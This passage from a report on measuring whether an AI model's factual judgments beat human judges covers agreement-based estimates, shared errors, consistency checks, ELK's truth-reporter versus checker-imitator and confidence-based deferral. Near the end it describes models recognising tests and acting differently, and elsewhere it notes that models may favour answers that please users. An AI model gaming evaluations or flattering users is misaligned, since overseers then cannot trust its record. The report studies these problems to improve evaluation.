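(2*a*ₘ − 1)² = *c*ₘ₁ × *c*ₘ₂ ÷ *c*₁₂

If the model agrees with each human on 77% of claims and the humans agree with each other on 68%, the *c* values are 0.54, 0.54 and 0.36. The right-hand side is 0.81, so 2*a*ₘ − 1 is 0.9 and the model's accuracy is 95%. The same calculation for either human gives 80%.

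Joglekar and colleagues use this formula to evaluate crowd workers and show how to calculate the uncertainty of its estimates. With 1,000 claims, the 95% estimate in this example has a margin of error of about three percentage points. A test on claims with known answers would need only about 190 claims for the same precision, but ordinary claims are much easier to collect.

### When the humans share errors

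Now suppose the accuracies are still 95% and 80%, but the two humans tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of claims (0.2 × 0.2). If both are wrong on 12% instead, they agree on 84% of claims, and their *c* rises to 0.68. The model's errors are still independent of theirs, so it still agrees with each of them on 77%.

The formula now gives the model √(0.54² ÷ 0.68) = 0.65, or an accuracy of 83%, and each human √0.68 = 0.82, or 91%. This reverses the true ranking, and labelling more claims would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

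A smaller overlap is enough to cause this. The formula ranks the model above the humans only if the model agrees with them more often than they agree with each other. The annotator-replacement tests use nearly the same criterion, and it can mislead here for the same reason. In this example the ranking reverses once the correlation between the humans' errors exceeds 0.28, and in the earlier voting example with easy and hard claims, that correlation was 0.33. Joglekar and colleagues expect differences in difficulty to create only a small correlation, and found their estimates still very useful on real crowd data. The estimates may be good enough for finding the worst crowd workers, but it is harder to tell whether a model has become more accurate than its judges.

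The earlier example of common misconceptions shows the problem. One fifth of the claims in it concerned misconceptions, and each human gave the popular answer 95% of the time. The table gives the formula's results for that example and the two above.

| | Model–human agreement | Human–human agreement | Model's estimated accuracy (true) | Humans' estimated accuracy (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 77% | 68% | 95% (95%) | 80% (80%) |
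| Humans share some errors | 77% | 84% | 83% (95%) | 91% (80%) |
| Common misconceptions, perfect model | 77% | 90.5% | 80% (100%) | 95% (77%) |
| Common misconceptions, model repeats popular answers | 95% | 90.5% | 100% (80%) | 95% (77%) |

In the last two rows, the formula correctly estimates how often each judge gives the popular answer. A perfect model gives it 80% of the time, the humans 95% and the conformist model 100%. The formula finds whatever hidden yes-or-no answer best explains the agreement, and that answer may not be the true one.

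Errors that only the humans share lower the model's estimated accuracy, so they don't cast doubt on a result that puts the model ahead. Errors that the model shares with the humans, as in the last row, are a greater threat to such a result. A model trained on human labels may well make such errors.

With three judges, the agreement rates can't reveal the problem. There are three rates and three unknown accuracies, so some set of independent judges usually fits perfectly. A fourth judge makes a check possible. If errors are independent, two models and two humans should satisfy

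*c* between the models × *c* between the humans = (*c* between a model and a human)²

when the models are equally accurate and so are the humans. Adding a second 95% model with independent errors to the example gives 0.81 × 0.68 = 0.55 on the left and 0.29 on the right, which exposes the shared errors. It doesn't show whether the humans or the models share them. Adding a third human instead might reveal nothing, because if all three humans share errors to the same degree, the corresponding check succeeds. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, extend the idea to larger groups, in which every pair should fit the same pattern of products.

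### When the models share errors

A tester with only one human judge might use a second model as the third judge. Errors that both models make then bias the result in the models' favour.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much nine models from seven developers err together. On 1,000 questions about whether one text follows from another, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The earlier correction for claims from the same report works for judges too. It shows that *k* correlated judges carry only as much information as this number of independent ones:

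*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the average correlation. For nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time.

Suppose two models and a human are each right on 90% of claims, and the models' errors have this correlation of 0.39 while the human's errors are unrelated to theirs. The models agree with each other on 89% of claims, and each agrees with the human on 82%. The three-judge formula then estimates accuracy at 94% for the models and 86% for the human, although all three are equally accurate.

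Kohli also tried Dawid-Skene and votes weighted by accuracy. Even with access to the reference answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The reference answers were majority votes of 100 people, so if several models correctly rejected a popular mistake, Kohli's method would count this as a shared error. Kohli's estimates for human annotators, equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, are also too high, because a mistake that most of the 100 people made counts as correct.

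Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of classifier, and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. Shared errors may also become more common as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers.

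### Asking the same model ten times

Repeating a question to one model is easier than finding more judges, but the answers are even less independent. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven models whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model rated 250 items ten times with each of three prompts, for 52,500 ratings in all. On the subset with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the correlation between repeated ratings of an item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the formula above, ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. At these correlations, even an unlimited number of ratings would carry less information than two independent ones.

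Zhang and Martinez then estimated the models' error rates with a *binomial* version of the Dawid-Skene approach, which treats the ten ratings as independent. If a model accepts the same wrong answer all ten times, that consistency counts as evidence of accuracy. The method underestimated the total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and data, typically by 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from human labels.

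Their alternative, a *beta-binomial* model, gives each item its own probability of acceptance, which allows for a model being consistently wrong about some items. The method needs at least five ratings per item to estimate the correlation along with the error rates. It corrects much of the false confidence, but it can't recover information missing from the repeated ratings. On the balanced data, its intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the right value about 90% of the time, but they averaged 53 points wide, too wide for most comparisons. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the method still underestimated a total error rate of 25% by about 19 points.

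### Two groups of claims

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way to estimate accuracy using only two judges. They wanted to evaluate a new medical test against an older one that also made mistakes. They observed that a computer's diagnoses look less accurate than they are when researchers treat a physician's diagnoses as correct. Scoring a model against inaccurate human labels creates the same problem.

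Their solution is to apply both tests to two groups of patients, one with more disease than the other. There are then six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of sick patients in each group. Each group provides three independent numbers, because there are four possible combinations of results and their shares add up to 100%. Six numbers are enough to find six unknowns if three assumptions hold:

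- the tests err independently once the patient's true condition is fixed;
- each test has the same error rates in both groups;
- the groups contain different shares of sick patients.

Hui and Walter tried this on two tuberculosis tests, Mantoux and Tine, using 555 people from an American school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%. An earlier study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis had found that Mantoux missed 3.0% and Tine 3.3%. The estimates are within 0.4 percentage points of those figures, but they have Mantoux missing more cases than Tine, while the earlier study found the opposite. The difference between the tests is too small for either study to detect.

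The independence assumption is questionable even here. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of an infection in sheep and goats, handles a similar problem by adding terms for errors shared by two tests that measure the same biological process. Each term is another unknown, so estimating it requires more information from the data.

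For factual claims, the second assumption is just as doubtful. Suppose a tester compares a model with a human on social media claims, of which 50% are true, and encyclopedia claims, of which 90% are true. In both groups, the model is right on 95% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones. The human accepts 90% of the true claims in both groups, but accepts 10% of the false social media claims and 50% of the false encyclopedia claims, which are subtler. The model and the human both accept 50% of the first group and 86% of the second. Because these acceptance rates match, the method must give the model and the human the same error rates. It estimates that both accept 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones, so it fails to show that the model is more accurate.

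Models' error rates may vary too. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that when a model judges records of what AI agents did, its error rates can depend on the records, so rates measured on one agent's records may not hold for another's.

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) reports mixed results with machine-learning classifiers. The paper uses two classifiers trained on different columns of census-type data to estimate, separately for men and women, the share of people earning over $50,000. The interval contained the true share for men and came within 0.7 points of it for women. On breast cancer data, the intervals missed the true share in both groups.

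The paper divides census-type data by sex and uses two classifiers trained on different columns to estimate an interval for the share of each group earning over $50,000. The interval contained the true share for men and came within 0.7 points of it for women. On a breast cancer dataset, the intervals missed the true share in both groups.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, form the groups from a model's own scores. Two annotators label the same items, which the researchers divide into those the model scores as likely positive and those it scores as unlikely. If the assumptions hold, the labels in the two groups are enough to find the annotators' error rates, which Hanada and Futami then use to check the model's predicted probabilities. The scores don't have to be accurate, as long as the two groups contain different shares of positives.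 But among items with the same true label, the annotators' error rates must not depend on the model's score. This is doubtful for factual claims, because a false claim that the model scores as likely true will often seem plausible to people too.

The method can also require a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a test for tuberculosis in cattle, calculates that 50,000 samples would be enough to estimate a detection rate of 70% to within about five percentage points. If researchers already knew which animals were infected, they would need only about 320 infected animals for the same precision.

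### What the answers show without assumptions about errors

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without assumptions about how models' errors depend on one another, the models' answers alone are consistent with any share of the claims being true, from 0% to 100%.

If the models produce every pattern of answers equally often for true and false claims, the observed patterns will be the same whether 10% or 90% of the claims are true. Adding models or prompts doesn't rule out this possibility. Assuming that true claims receive at least as many "true" votes as false claims do doesn't rule it out either, because the numbers could be equal.

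Agreement rates alone can't rule out a perfect model or a perfect human, because any one judge's answers might all be correct. But they do set some limits. When two judges disagree on a true-or-false claim, one of them is wrong. If two humans agree on 68% of claims, their error rates add up to at least 32%, so at least one of them is wrong on 16% or more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) develops this reasoning by finding every evaluation that is logically consistent with the judges' answers, including evaluations in which judges make the same errors.

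Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum for the models' shared errors without any labels, but it misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

To learn more, a tester needs outside *calibration*, which here means evidence about a judge's error rates from claims with known answers. Suppose such evidence shows that a judge accepts at least a share *a* of true claims and rejects at least a share *b* of false ones. If the judge accepts a share *w* of a new set, then

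(*w* + *b* − 1) ÷ *b* ≤ share of true claims ≤ *w* ÷ *a*

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 texts. Experts had judged 65.0% of them toxic, and GPT-4 flagged 56.2%. Cautious estimates from the expert labels suggest that GPT-4 flags at least 75.5% of toxic texts and clears at least 82.3% of the others. The formula then puts the toxic share between 46.8% and 74.4%. This range contains the experts' figure and doesn't assume that errors are independent, but it is wide, and adding GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 didn't narrow it. Using the same bounds on new texts would require GPT-4 to be at least as accurate on those texts.

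The models' errors in this example were also far from independent. All three models missed the same 14.2% of the toxic texts. If their errors had been independent, the expected share would have been 4.5%, the product of their individual miss rates.

### When these estimates are worth having

Estimates from agreement are most credible when the judges have different reasons to err. A model that searches the web and a specialist who works from laboratory records are a better pair than two models trained on similar text. A tester can use claims with known answers to check whether two judges' errors are related. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the specialists and the AI agent were both wrong on about as many hidden claims as would be expected if their errors were unrelated. This gives some support for assuming that their errors are independent on similar claims, but not for assuming the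 same of two specialists or two agents.

The judges also have to distinguish true claims from false ones reasonably well. Zhang and Martinez measure this as the share of correct items a model accepts minus the share of incorrect items it accepts. Their beta-binomial estimates of the share of correct items were off by an average of 2.7 points when this difference was above 0.8, and by 33.5 points when it was below 0.2. They recommend measuring the difference on a small labelled sample before relying on estimates made without labels.

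The tester can check the method on the same sample by hiding the known answers, estimating everyone's accuracy from agreement alone and comparing the estimates with the real accuracies. If the method ranks the model and the humans wrongly there, the tester shouldn't use it to decide between them on other claims. If it ranks them correctly, the estimates can help the tester find unusually poor judges or decide which subjects to check first, with almost no extra work. For deciding whether the model has overtaken the humans, a few hundred known answers are usually better evidence than thousands of unlabelled claims, and the tester can also use them later to correct the model's labels.

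## What consistency, explanations and track record can show

It takes time to gather known answers and find careful umpires. Until a tester has enough of both, people tend to judge a model by whether it contradicts itself, whether its explanations hold up and whether it has been right before. A contradiction proves that the model has made a mistake, but consistent answers can still be false.

### Contradictions

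Suppose a tester asks a model whether ethanol boils at 78 °C and, separately, whether it is true that ethanol does not boil at 78 °C. Exactly one of the two claims is true. If the model accepts both or rejects both, one of its answers is right and the other is wrong. If it accepts one and rejects the other, its answers are either both right or both wrong. Let *d* be the share of such pairs on which the model contradicts itself, and *w* the share on which both answers are wrong. Then

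share of wrong answers = *d* ÷ 2 + *w*

Without knowing the truth, the tester can't measure *w*, which could be anything from 0 to 1 − *d*. The share of wrong answers is therefore at least *d*/2 and at most 1 − *d*/2, so even a model that never contradicts itself could be wrong on every answer. A model that contradicts itself on 30 of 200 pairs is wrong on at least 7.5% and at most 92.5% of its 400 answers.

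The same limits apply to people. Contradiction rates alone can never show whether a model or human judges are more accurate, because each side's range of possible error rates is centred on 50% and the two ranges therefore always overlap. Judges who contradict themselves on 40% of pairs are wrong on at least 20% of their answers, but a model that contradicts itself on only 2% of pairs could still be wrong more often.

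A contradiction can also come from the wording. According to *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), models often repeat their original answer when a question is negated, changing it in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. A model that overlooks the word "not" may still know the boiling point of ethanol. All its errors could be on the negated claims, which nobody would ask about in practice, so *d*/2 is the minimum error rate across both wordings, not for the original claims alone. The two claims also have to be exact opposites. "The building has 67 stories" and "the building has 70 stories" can't both be true, but they can both be false, so a model can reject both without contradicting itself.

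Checking a model's answers for contradictions can miss many errors. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared. Training for consistency makes the check less effective, because a model that has learned to give opposite answers to opposite claims will rarely contradict itself even when it is wrong.

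### Consistency checks for superhuman models

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a way to test models that people can no longer grade. It checks whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent, even when the correct answers are unknown. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Otherwise, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

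Their main test was on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns changes nothing about the game, but in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions it changed Leela's rating by more than 0.05, and in 0.09% by more than 0.5. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. A search designed to find inconsistent positions turned up as many as nine times more failures than random sampling, so a model that passes a random check may still have rare, serious faults.

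These failures are real errors that a beginner could recognise, but Leela would still beat every grandmaster. So finding contradictions in a model's answers does not show that people are more accurate.

In a follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether more consistent models are also more accurate. They applied ten rules to forecasters built on eight language models and compared the violations with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The rule that most closely tracked accuracy was that the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, must equal the probability of both. Violations of this rule correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the rule that the probabilities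 of an event and its negation must add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. On the second set, forecasters that broke the negation rule more tended to be slightly more accurate.

Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy probably exists because stronger models are better at both. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation rule without knowing anything. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts on related questions to fit together, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. Consistency is therefore a reasonable way to screen existing models, but it loses its value once developers optimise for it.

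Coherence can nevertheless be useful in training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which trains a model on labels it generated itself. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the method did as well as training on correct labels and better than training on labels from crowd workers. This is good evidence that a model can contain more accurate answers than its human labellers would give. But the researchers needed the correct labels to check that the method had worked.

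### Goldman's two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. Someone deciding whether to believe a model or a human specialist has the same problem. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments that each expert gives;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. assessments by third parties, including formal qualifications;
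4. signs of interests or bias;
5. the experts' past records.

Arguments are hard to use because they consist largely of statements a layperson can't assess, which Goldman calls *esoteric*, rather than *exoteric* statements, which a layperson can. A reader who knew no archaeology could have spotted ChatGPT's mistake about Tell es-Sakan by looking at a map, but few readers could judge whether a study of common gene variants applies to carriers of a rare one. An explanation is therefore most useful when its exoteric steps would expose a mistake, but only to readers who check those steps.

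Goldman also says a layperson can judge experts' arguments indirectly, without following the details. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the layperson may reasonably infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quickness and polish are poor signs because skilled debaters can have both without knowing the subject. They are even weaker signs in a language model, which can produce a fluent reply to any objection within seconds, whether or not the objection is correct.

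Other experts' agreement is worth less than their number suggests if they tend to make the same mistakes. Goldman shows why with a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable some evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose a model accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Its acceptance then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 90 ÷ 10 = 9. A second model adds

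P(second accepts, given that the first accepts and the claim is true) ÷ P(second accepts, given that the first accepts and the claim is false)

If the second model is equally accurate and errs independently, its agreement multiplies the odds by another 9, for a combined factor of 81. If it accepts 95% of the true claims that the first accepts but also 60% of the false ones, its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.6, for a combined factor of about 14. If it repeats the first model's answer equally often whether that answer is right or wrong, the factor is 1, so its agreement doesn't change the odds. Goldman gives the example of a guru with devoted followers, where an outsider learns nothing about whether the guru is right from the number of followers.

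A layperson may not know which sources depend on which others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection between them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

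A model's benchmark score is the equivalent of a person's qualification. Goldman treats qualifications as a form of agreement, because examiners pass people who accept what the examiners believe. Similarly, a high score on a benchmark with human labels shows that the model agrees with the people who labeled it, even though the model may be more accurate than they are.

Interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites research finding that 38% of studies of new cancer drugs with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A model's developer has a similar interest in reporting high accuracy, which is a reason to prefer tests by outsiders. The model may also have learned to favour some answers, such as those that please its users. A tester can look for this by comparing its error rates on claims that users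 would and would not like to be true.

Goldman thinks that the past record may be the best of the five sources. Laypeople can use it because a statement that only experts can check (esoteric) can later become one that anyone can check (exoteric). In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such statements right in advance must know something that laypeople don't.

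### Reporting the truth or predicting the checker

A good record can still leave it unclear what the model has learned to do. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch through a camera and train the system to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The system might learn to report what it knows about the diamond, or it might learn to predict what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, a system that reports what it knows will say the diamond is gone, while one that predicts people's conclusions will say it is still there.

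On factual claims, a model may be a *truth-reporter*, which gives the answer best supported by what it knows, or a *checker-imitator*, which gives the answer a human checker would give. The two give the same answers when the checker is right, so training on those answers can't favour one over the other. When the checker makes a mistake, the training data favour the imitator, because it reproduces the mistake.

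Suppose a careful checker is right on 950 of 1,000 true-or-false claims. One model gives the true answer 90% of the time, and another imitates the checker, giving the checker's answer 90% of the time. Each model misses its target answer at random.

| | Truth-reporter | Checker-imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 950 claims that the checker gets right | 90% | 90% |
| Right on the 50 claims that the checker gets wrong | 90% | 10% |
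| Right on all 1,000 | 90% | 86% |
| Agrees with the checker on all 1,000 | 86% | 90% |

A tester who scores the two against the checker's labels will prefer the imitator. Suppose instead that the tester knows the true answers and at first considers a model equally likely to be either kind. Correct answers on the 950 claims, however many there are, don't change the odds, because both kinds answer those claims correctly 90% of the time. A correct answer on one of the other 50 is nine times as likely from a truth-reporter as from an imitator, so two of them raise the odds to 81 to 1 in favor of a truth-reporter. But a random sample of 20 claims has a 36% chance of containing none of those 50.

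The tester therefore needs claims that careful checkers get wrong, and another way of knowing the truth. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits one that an observer hasn't thought of, the observer will see nothing wrong, but the operator will know what happened. Similarly, a tester who alters sentences in a report knows what was changed, and the useful alterations are those that good checkers fail to catch.

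Christiano and colleagues also explain that a model might pass this test without being a truth-reporter, by imitating a more thorough person who would examine all hundred weaknesses. Imitating a specialist would still be a great improvement if the model is to replace raters who spend two minutes on each sentence. But to find out whether the model is more accurate than specialists, the tester needs claims that specialists get wrong.

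The hidden claims of Huang and colleagues include 56 that the unaided specialists got wrong. The AI agent was right on 71% of these and on 74% of the claims the specialists got right, so it was not just predicting their answers. But at least 33 of the 56 were false claims that the specialists had accepted, and the agent's tendency to reject claims helped it on those. So the tester also needs true claims that specialists wrongly reject.

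Consistency checks can't replace such claims. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a model could always learn to pass any consistency check people can apply, though they call their argument far from conclusive. Their problem is also harder than checking facts, because they want a method that works even when people have no way to find out the truth. People can usually settle a checkable claim by a slower, more reliable method. A real model may also report the truth about dates but give the answers a human checker would give about popular misconceptions, so a good result on one subject doesn't show that the model reports the truth on another.

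### When a past record supports trust in new answers

Goldman concedes that a juror cannot look up the records of rival expert witnesses, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, argues for giving up on the problem altogether. Someone assessing a model is in a better position, because the model can be tested on thousands of claims in an afternoon, but it is hard to decide what the results imply about other claims.

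Luck can produce a good record more easily with true-or-false claims than in Goldman's examples. A doctor who picks the right medicine from tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed, but if 1,000 people guess at ten true-or-false claims, about one of them will get all ten right. Even a model that got 60 out of 60 claims right could have an error rate of nearly 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

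That calculation applies only to claims like those in the record. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy claims and 45% of hard ones. If nine in ten of the tested claims are easy, it will be right on 90% of the test. If people then consult it mainly about claims on which they disagree, and seven in ten of those are hard, the same model will be right on only 60%. The mix of subjects matters in the same way, so a tester should report results separately by subject and difficulty, and rely on a result only for new claims of the same kind.

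How claims entered the record also matters. For example, Bayer's month of checking Wikipedia articles produced a record of ChatGPT's objections, so we can't tell from it how many errors ChatGPT missed. People who share impressive examples of a model's work leave out the failures, often without meaning to. Even an honest record contains only claims that somebody managed to settle, and these may be easier than the ones still in dispute. The best protection is to choose the claims at random before seeing any answers, and to count those that nobody could settle instead of dropping them.

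Finally, a record can mislead if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work and asked which came from tests and which from real use. For a randomly chosen pair with one of each, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Newer models have since replaced these, and within each developer's family the newest did best, so current ones can probably do it more reliably. The format may have given some of the tests away, because many of them were short questions and answers, while coding sessions were more common among the records of real use. A typical test of factual accuracy has the same question-and-answer format, so models may recognise it in the same way.

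A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and noticing one may not change its answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It also cites experiments in which changing models' awareness of being tested did alter their safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Most of this evidence is about whether models behave well, and a model has less obvious reason to change its answer about the height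 of a building. It might still search more thoroughly when it recognises a test, which would make its test record better than its everyday work.

A tester can largely avoid the problem by drawing claims at random from the model's ordinary work after it has answered them. There is then no special test for the model to recognise, and the sample reflects the subjects and difficulty of the claims people bring to the model.

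## Deciding claim by claim whose answer should stand

A model can be more accurate than human judges overall but less accurate on some claims. If a tester can identify those claims in advance, having people decide them and the model decide the rest will produce more accurate answers than relying on either alone. Testers usually find them by checking how confident the model is in each answer.

### Calibrated confidence

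Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often the answer is right. For example, a calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives answers with 80% confidence. Testers check this on claims with known answers by grouping the model's verdicts by confidence and counting how many in each group are right.

Calibration alone doesn't show which claims people should decide. A model that is right on 88% of claims and reports 88% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a tester find the claims it gets wrong. For that, its confidence has to be lower on those claims. A model that is always overconfident can still be useful if it is less confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers, because the tester can require higher confidence before accepting an answer.

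Suppose a calibrated model has confidence *c* in its answer to a claim, and people are right on a share *h* of such claims. A wrong answer does harm *L* and a human check costs *k*. Giving the claim to people reduces the expected harm by (*h* − *c*) × *L*, so it is worth the cost when

*c* < *h* − *k* ÷ *L*

If people are right 75% of the time and a check costs a twentieth as much as an error, people should decide the claims on which the model's confidence is below 70%. The model's answer should still stand on a claim where its confidence is low but people are even less likely to be right.

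### How the Google DeepMind study divided the work

Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used the majority verdict, or "gold label", as ground truth.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from fact-checks written by people. For each sentence, it

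1. splits the sentence into separate factual claims;
2. searches the web for evidence for and against each one;
3. selects word-for-word quotations from the results;
4. explains what the evidence implies about each claim;
5. rates each claim and then the sentence, which is accurate only if every claim in it is.

The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and its share of the remaining outputs became the AI's confidence. If the verdict is "accurate" in 24 of 32 outputs, the confidence is 0.75. Confidence can't fall below 0.5 because there are only two verdicts.

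This kind of confidence can mislead, since a model may make the same mistake every time, but in this study it was fairly well calibrated. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time.

The human judges were 475 crowd workers, who rated all the sentences without AI help. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time and their majority vote 80.6%, compared with 87.7% for the AI. (An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the same majority vote, still below the AI.) Jain and colleagues then used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority's verdict otherwise.

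The published percentages imply roughly the following numbers of correct answers:

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or less | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 (92%) | 1,346 (82%) |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,546 (80.6%) |

The combination gets 1,713 of 1,918 answers right (1,513 from the AI and 200 from people), an accuracy of 89.3%. This is only 1.6 percentage points higher than the AI alone, because people decide only 15% of the sentences and are only 11 points more accurate than the AI on those.

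The rule works because low confidence signals more difficulty for the AI than for people. The AI's accuracy is about 32 points lower on low-confidence sentences than on high-confidence ones, while the human majority's is about 11 points lower. If the two drops had been equal, the AI would have stayed more accurate in both groups, and there would have been no reason to hand any sentences over to people.

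The rule can't fix mistakes the AI makes when its confidence is above the threshold, because no person reviews those sentences. In the table, 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were of this kind. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences below the threshold correctly, the combined accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

### What raters saw and how it changed their answers

People can also decide the difficult claims with the AI's help. The AI is less accurate than they are on these 280 sentences, but it may still have found a useful web page before reaching the wrong verdict.

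Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments, each with a separate group of about 72 raters. One group worked without the AI's output, and the others saw different parts of it. In the debate version, raters saw an AI argument that the sentence was accurate side by side with one that it was not. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences, both overall and split by whether the AI's verdict was right.

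| What raters saw | Overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| One-turn debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The paper does not report the 45% figure, which is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right and much worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, leaving an overall gain too small to distinguish from chance. Raters who saw the verdict and a confidence score but no reasoning also did significantly worse when the AI was wrong, even though the score indicated that the AI was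 unsure.

Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw these results did slightly better than unassisted raters, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may be useful, and even correct, when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them.

Debate didn't raise accuracy, but this was a weak test of debate. The AI hadn't been trained to argue for both sides, and raters were given twice as much text as in the next longest version and may have ignored it.

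Offering a bonus for accuracy didn't stop raters from following the AI's mistakes either. Some groups could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Unassisted raters with this offer did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%), but raters who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse on them than unassisted raters.

In other experiments, too, evidence was safer than explanations, with one apparent exception. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs were about as accurate as those who had the whole article, and faster. People who saw an AI explanation were also fast but caught fewer errors. The explanations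 came from a model instructed to justify the answer, which probably made them more misleading than a neutral assessment.

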